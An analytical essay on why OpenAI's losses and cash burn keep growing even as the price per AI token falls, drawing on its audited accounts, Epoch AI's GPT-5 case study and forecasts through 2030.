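In *The plummeting cost of intelligence*, written soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in late 2024, Jaipuria argued that the cost of using AI was falling rapidly and might approach zero for most purposes. OpenAI's own costs have risen, however. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than its revenue for the year.

Jaipuria was writing about the price of a fixed quality of output. OpenAI's spending also depends on how much people use its models and on what it costs to build better ones. Jaipuria is not known to have commented on whether OpenAI can cover its costs, or on its advertising.

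### Why the price of AI fell

Jaipuria takes the essay's main figure, a 240-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level output over 18 months, from a chart by Elad Gil. The chart's starting price of $180 per million tokens looks high, because GPT-4's launch prices for input and output add up to only $90. Gil probably used a more expensive version of the model. Starting from the standard version, the fall would be about 120-fold.

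Jaipuria gives five causes for the decline, and they affect OpenAI in different ways. Three of them make a token cheaper to produce:

- Specialized chips and better software get more work out of each dollar of computing. Amazon advertised up to 70% lower cost per inference on its own chips.
- Small models have caught up with older large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B roughly matched a model almost nine times its size from a year earlier.
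- New designs, such as state space models, need less computing for similar results.

The other two are less favorable to OpenAI. Competition from open models and rival suppliers lowers the price OpenAI can charge, even if its costs haven't fallen. And when a small model on a phone or laptop answers a question, OpenAI avoids the computing cost but has no service to charge for.

Gil's figure is out of date, but prices have kept falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Gil's chart works out at about 39-fold a year. Epoch's measure is more useful because it counts the cost of the whole answer, and a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them. Estimates also vary a lot by task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones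 that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

### Why cheaper tokens need not lower the bill

OpenAI's inference bill is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has grown very quickly. Altman wrote in a February 2025 post, quoted in Willison (2025), that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use."

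People also switch to stronger models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On the same set of tests in 2025, GPT-4.1 produced 7 million tokens and the reasoning model o4-mini produced 72 million, according to AI Engineer. Jaipuria expected o1 to raise costs this way, but only temporarily.

In a hypothetical example, a company answers a billion questions a month with a basic model. A year later, the basic model's cost per token has fallen by 90%, but people ask three times as many questions and send half of them to a stronger model.

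| | Questions a month | Tokens per question | Cost per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, basic model | 1 billion | 1,000 | $10 | $10 million |
| Year 2, basic model | 1.5 billion | 1,000 | $1 | $1.5 million |
| Year 2, stronger model | 1.5 billion | 10,000 | $3 | $45 million |

The bill rises from $10 million to $46.5 million. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which a resource gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described the AI computing market this way in April.

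Only API customers pay for the extra tokens, so the larger bill is a problem when subscribers or free users run it up.

### Inference, training and commitments

The best figures for OpenAI's spending come from its audited accounts, which Zitron published in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
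|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Cost of revenue is mostly inference. Research and development covers training, experiments and researchers' pay, and it exceeded total revenue in both years. Even if inference had cost nothing, OpenAI would have lost more than $13 billion in 2025. The price decline Jaipuria described therefore applies to the smaller part of the shortfall.

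The forecasts for 2026 have similar proportions. Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. The Decoder reports a plan to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Each generation of models costs more to train. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did.

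OpenAI's audited accounts show a gross margin of 43% for 2025, up from 28% in 2024. The Decoder reports a margin of 33%, against a target of 46%. Muppidi, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, attributes the shortfall to server costs that grew faster than revenue. The 33% is an "adjusted" figure that seems to include the cost of all computing for free users, some of which the audited cost of revenue leaves out.

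OpenAI has also signed contracts to buy computing capacity in later years, and most of that money doesn't appear in its accounts yet. By November 2025 these contracts included $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon, according to a Fortune (2025) report on an analysis by the bank HSBC. HSBC expected OpenAI to be $207 billion short of the money it would need by 2030.

### Losses and cash burn in 2026

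OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Revenue grew much faster, so the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

A higher third-quarter figure of $13.5 billion also circulates. It includes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay that the adjusted figure excludes, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Neither figure equals cash burn, because paying staff in stock uses no cash, while buying equipment uses cash at once even though the accounts spread the cost over several years.

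OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to a report in The Information that Dina (2026) summarized in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow over 2026–2030. According to 鲍's (2026) account of that report, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, OpenAI expected about $840 billion of revenue over the five years and about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, so these costs alone would exceed its revenue. If the five-year total still holds, OpenAI will burn $193 billion between 2028 and 2030, which is more per year than it is burning now.

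The Decoder describes $665 billion as OpenAI's expected cash burn through 2030. But in the original report, Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, that figure is the cost of running and training models, before subtracting any revenue.

These projections change every few months. In November 2025 OpenAI expected about $200 billion of revenue in 2030, according to Fortune (2025). It raised that forecast to more than $280 billion by February 2026 and to $350 billion by the summer. The spending forecast rose too, from $665 billion in February to $856 billion in the September report. The expected shortfall shrank slightly, from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in September, but that was before news of the overrun in 2026.

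The forecast for 2027 looks especially optimistic. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, but it told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September. If the run rate starts 2027 at that level and grows steadily, it has to reach about $190 billion by December for the year's revenue to total $105 billion. That 3.8-fold increase would be faster than OpenAI's average annual growth since 2023, and from a much larger base.

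Investors have to cover any shortfall. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but 鲍 reports that the money could run out as early as 2028. OpenAI is now struggling to close a $20 billion round. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

### Epoch AI's case study of GPT-5

AI executives often defend these losses by saying that each model is profitable and that only spending on the next one causes the loss. Dubach discusses an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion training a successor, so it reports an $800 million loss even though the first model earned twice its cost.

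In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested this claim on GPT-5. OpenAI's finances aren't broken down by model, so they counted everything the company sold, including ChatGPT, the API and older models such as GPT-4o, while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

They put revenue for the period at about $6 billion and inference at about $4 billion, for a gross margin of around 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. Staff who worked on running the models cost about $1 billion, marketing $500 million and administration $200 million. After those costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, before paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their partnership.

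Those figures exclude development costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At a gross profit of $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover that spending, but OpenAI replaced it after four, when it had made only about $2 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. A model can therefore earn more than it costs to run and still lose money overall if a better one arrives before it recovers its development cost.

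The choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues admit, and some of that research will also help later models. On the other hand, they assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and the audited figure turned out to be $19.18 billion. Some of that may be stock pay that they counted differently, but it makes it less likely that GPT-5 paid for itself. (Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.)

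Whether revenue can cover OpenAI's spending depends on how fast that spending grows from one model to the next. If OpenAI stopped increasing its research budget, revenue from each model would only have to catch up with a fixed amount. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, however, OpenAI's spending on computing is still tripling every year, about as fast as its revenue has grown.

### Advertising and business customers

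Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, or around $4 billion. With about 900 million weekly users, that is $4 to $5 per person a year. Advertising is the most direct way to recover this money. Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), but OpenAI now says ads help it keep ChatGPT free or cheap.

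Ads were bringing in close to $1 billion a year by August 2026, or a little over $1 per user. That would have paid for about a quarter of the 2025 cost of serving free users, and it pays for less of the 2026 cost. In 2025, OpenAI forecast that revenue per free user would rise from $2 in 2026 to $15 in 2030 through ads or shopping commissions, according to The Decoder. At $15, free users would be clearly profitable if they cost no more to serve than they did in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues are less sure, and estimate that ads could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users.

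Business customers are a better prospect for now. They already provide more than half of revenue, and many pay by use. However, OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win them from Anthropic and suppliers of cheap open models. Because of this competition, which Jaipuria listed among his causes, customers get much of the benefit when inference becomes cheaper.

### Do losses grow with use?

Zitron draws the opposite conclusion from the audited accounts. He writes that OpenAI's losses are growing dramatically and that he isn't sure how the company can reach "any kind of sustainability."

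His headline figure, a nearly eightfold increase in net loss to $38.5 billion in 2025, exaggerates the problem because it reflects a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants. The charge affects how investors share the company and is not a cost of running it. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold.

Zitron also doubted in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* that OpenAI's 2025 revenue would reach $13 billion. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* pointed out that the accounts he later published showed that it did.

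The accounts mostly don't support the more serious version of his argument, that every new user makes the losses worse. Revenue rose by $9.4 billion in 2025 and the cost of revenue by $4.9 billion, which left $4.5 billion more to spend on other things. The operating loss grew mainly because research and development spending rose by $11.4 billion.

That reading could be wrong if OpenAI books the computing for free users as marketing, as Sevilla and colleagues suspect. Marketing costs rose by $4.6 billion in 2025, and adding them to the cost of revenue cancels out the whole increase in revenue. But Microsoft received $6 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue and only $527 million of the marketing expense. Unless OpenAI served most free users through other cloud companies, the cost of revenue probably already includes most of their computing.

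The 2026 figures support Zitron's argument better. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for each extra dollar it earned. The leaked results don't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training, and a large training run could explain the whole increase in costs.

Anthropic's results suggest that these losses are avoidable. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, but made a profit excluding stock pay. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's adjusted costs totaled about $21 billion. Anthropic also has far fewer consumer users, so it serves far fewer people for free.
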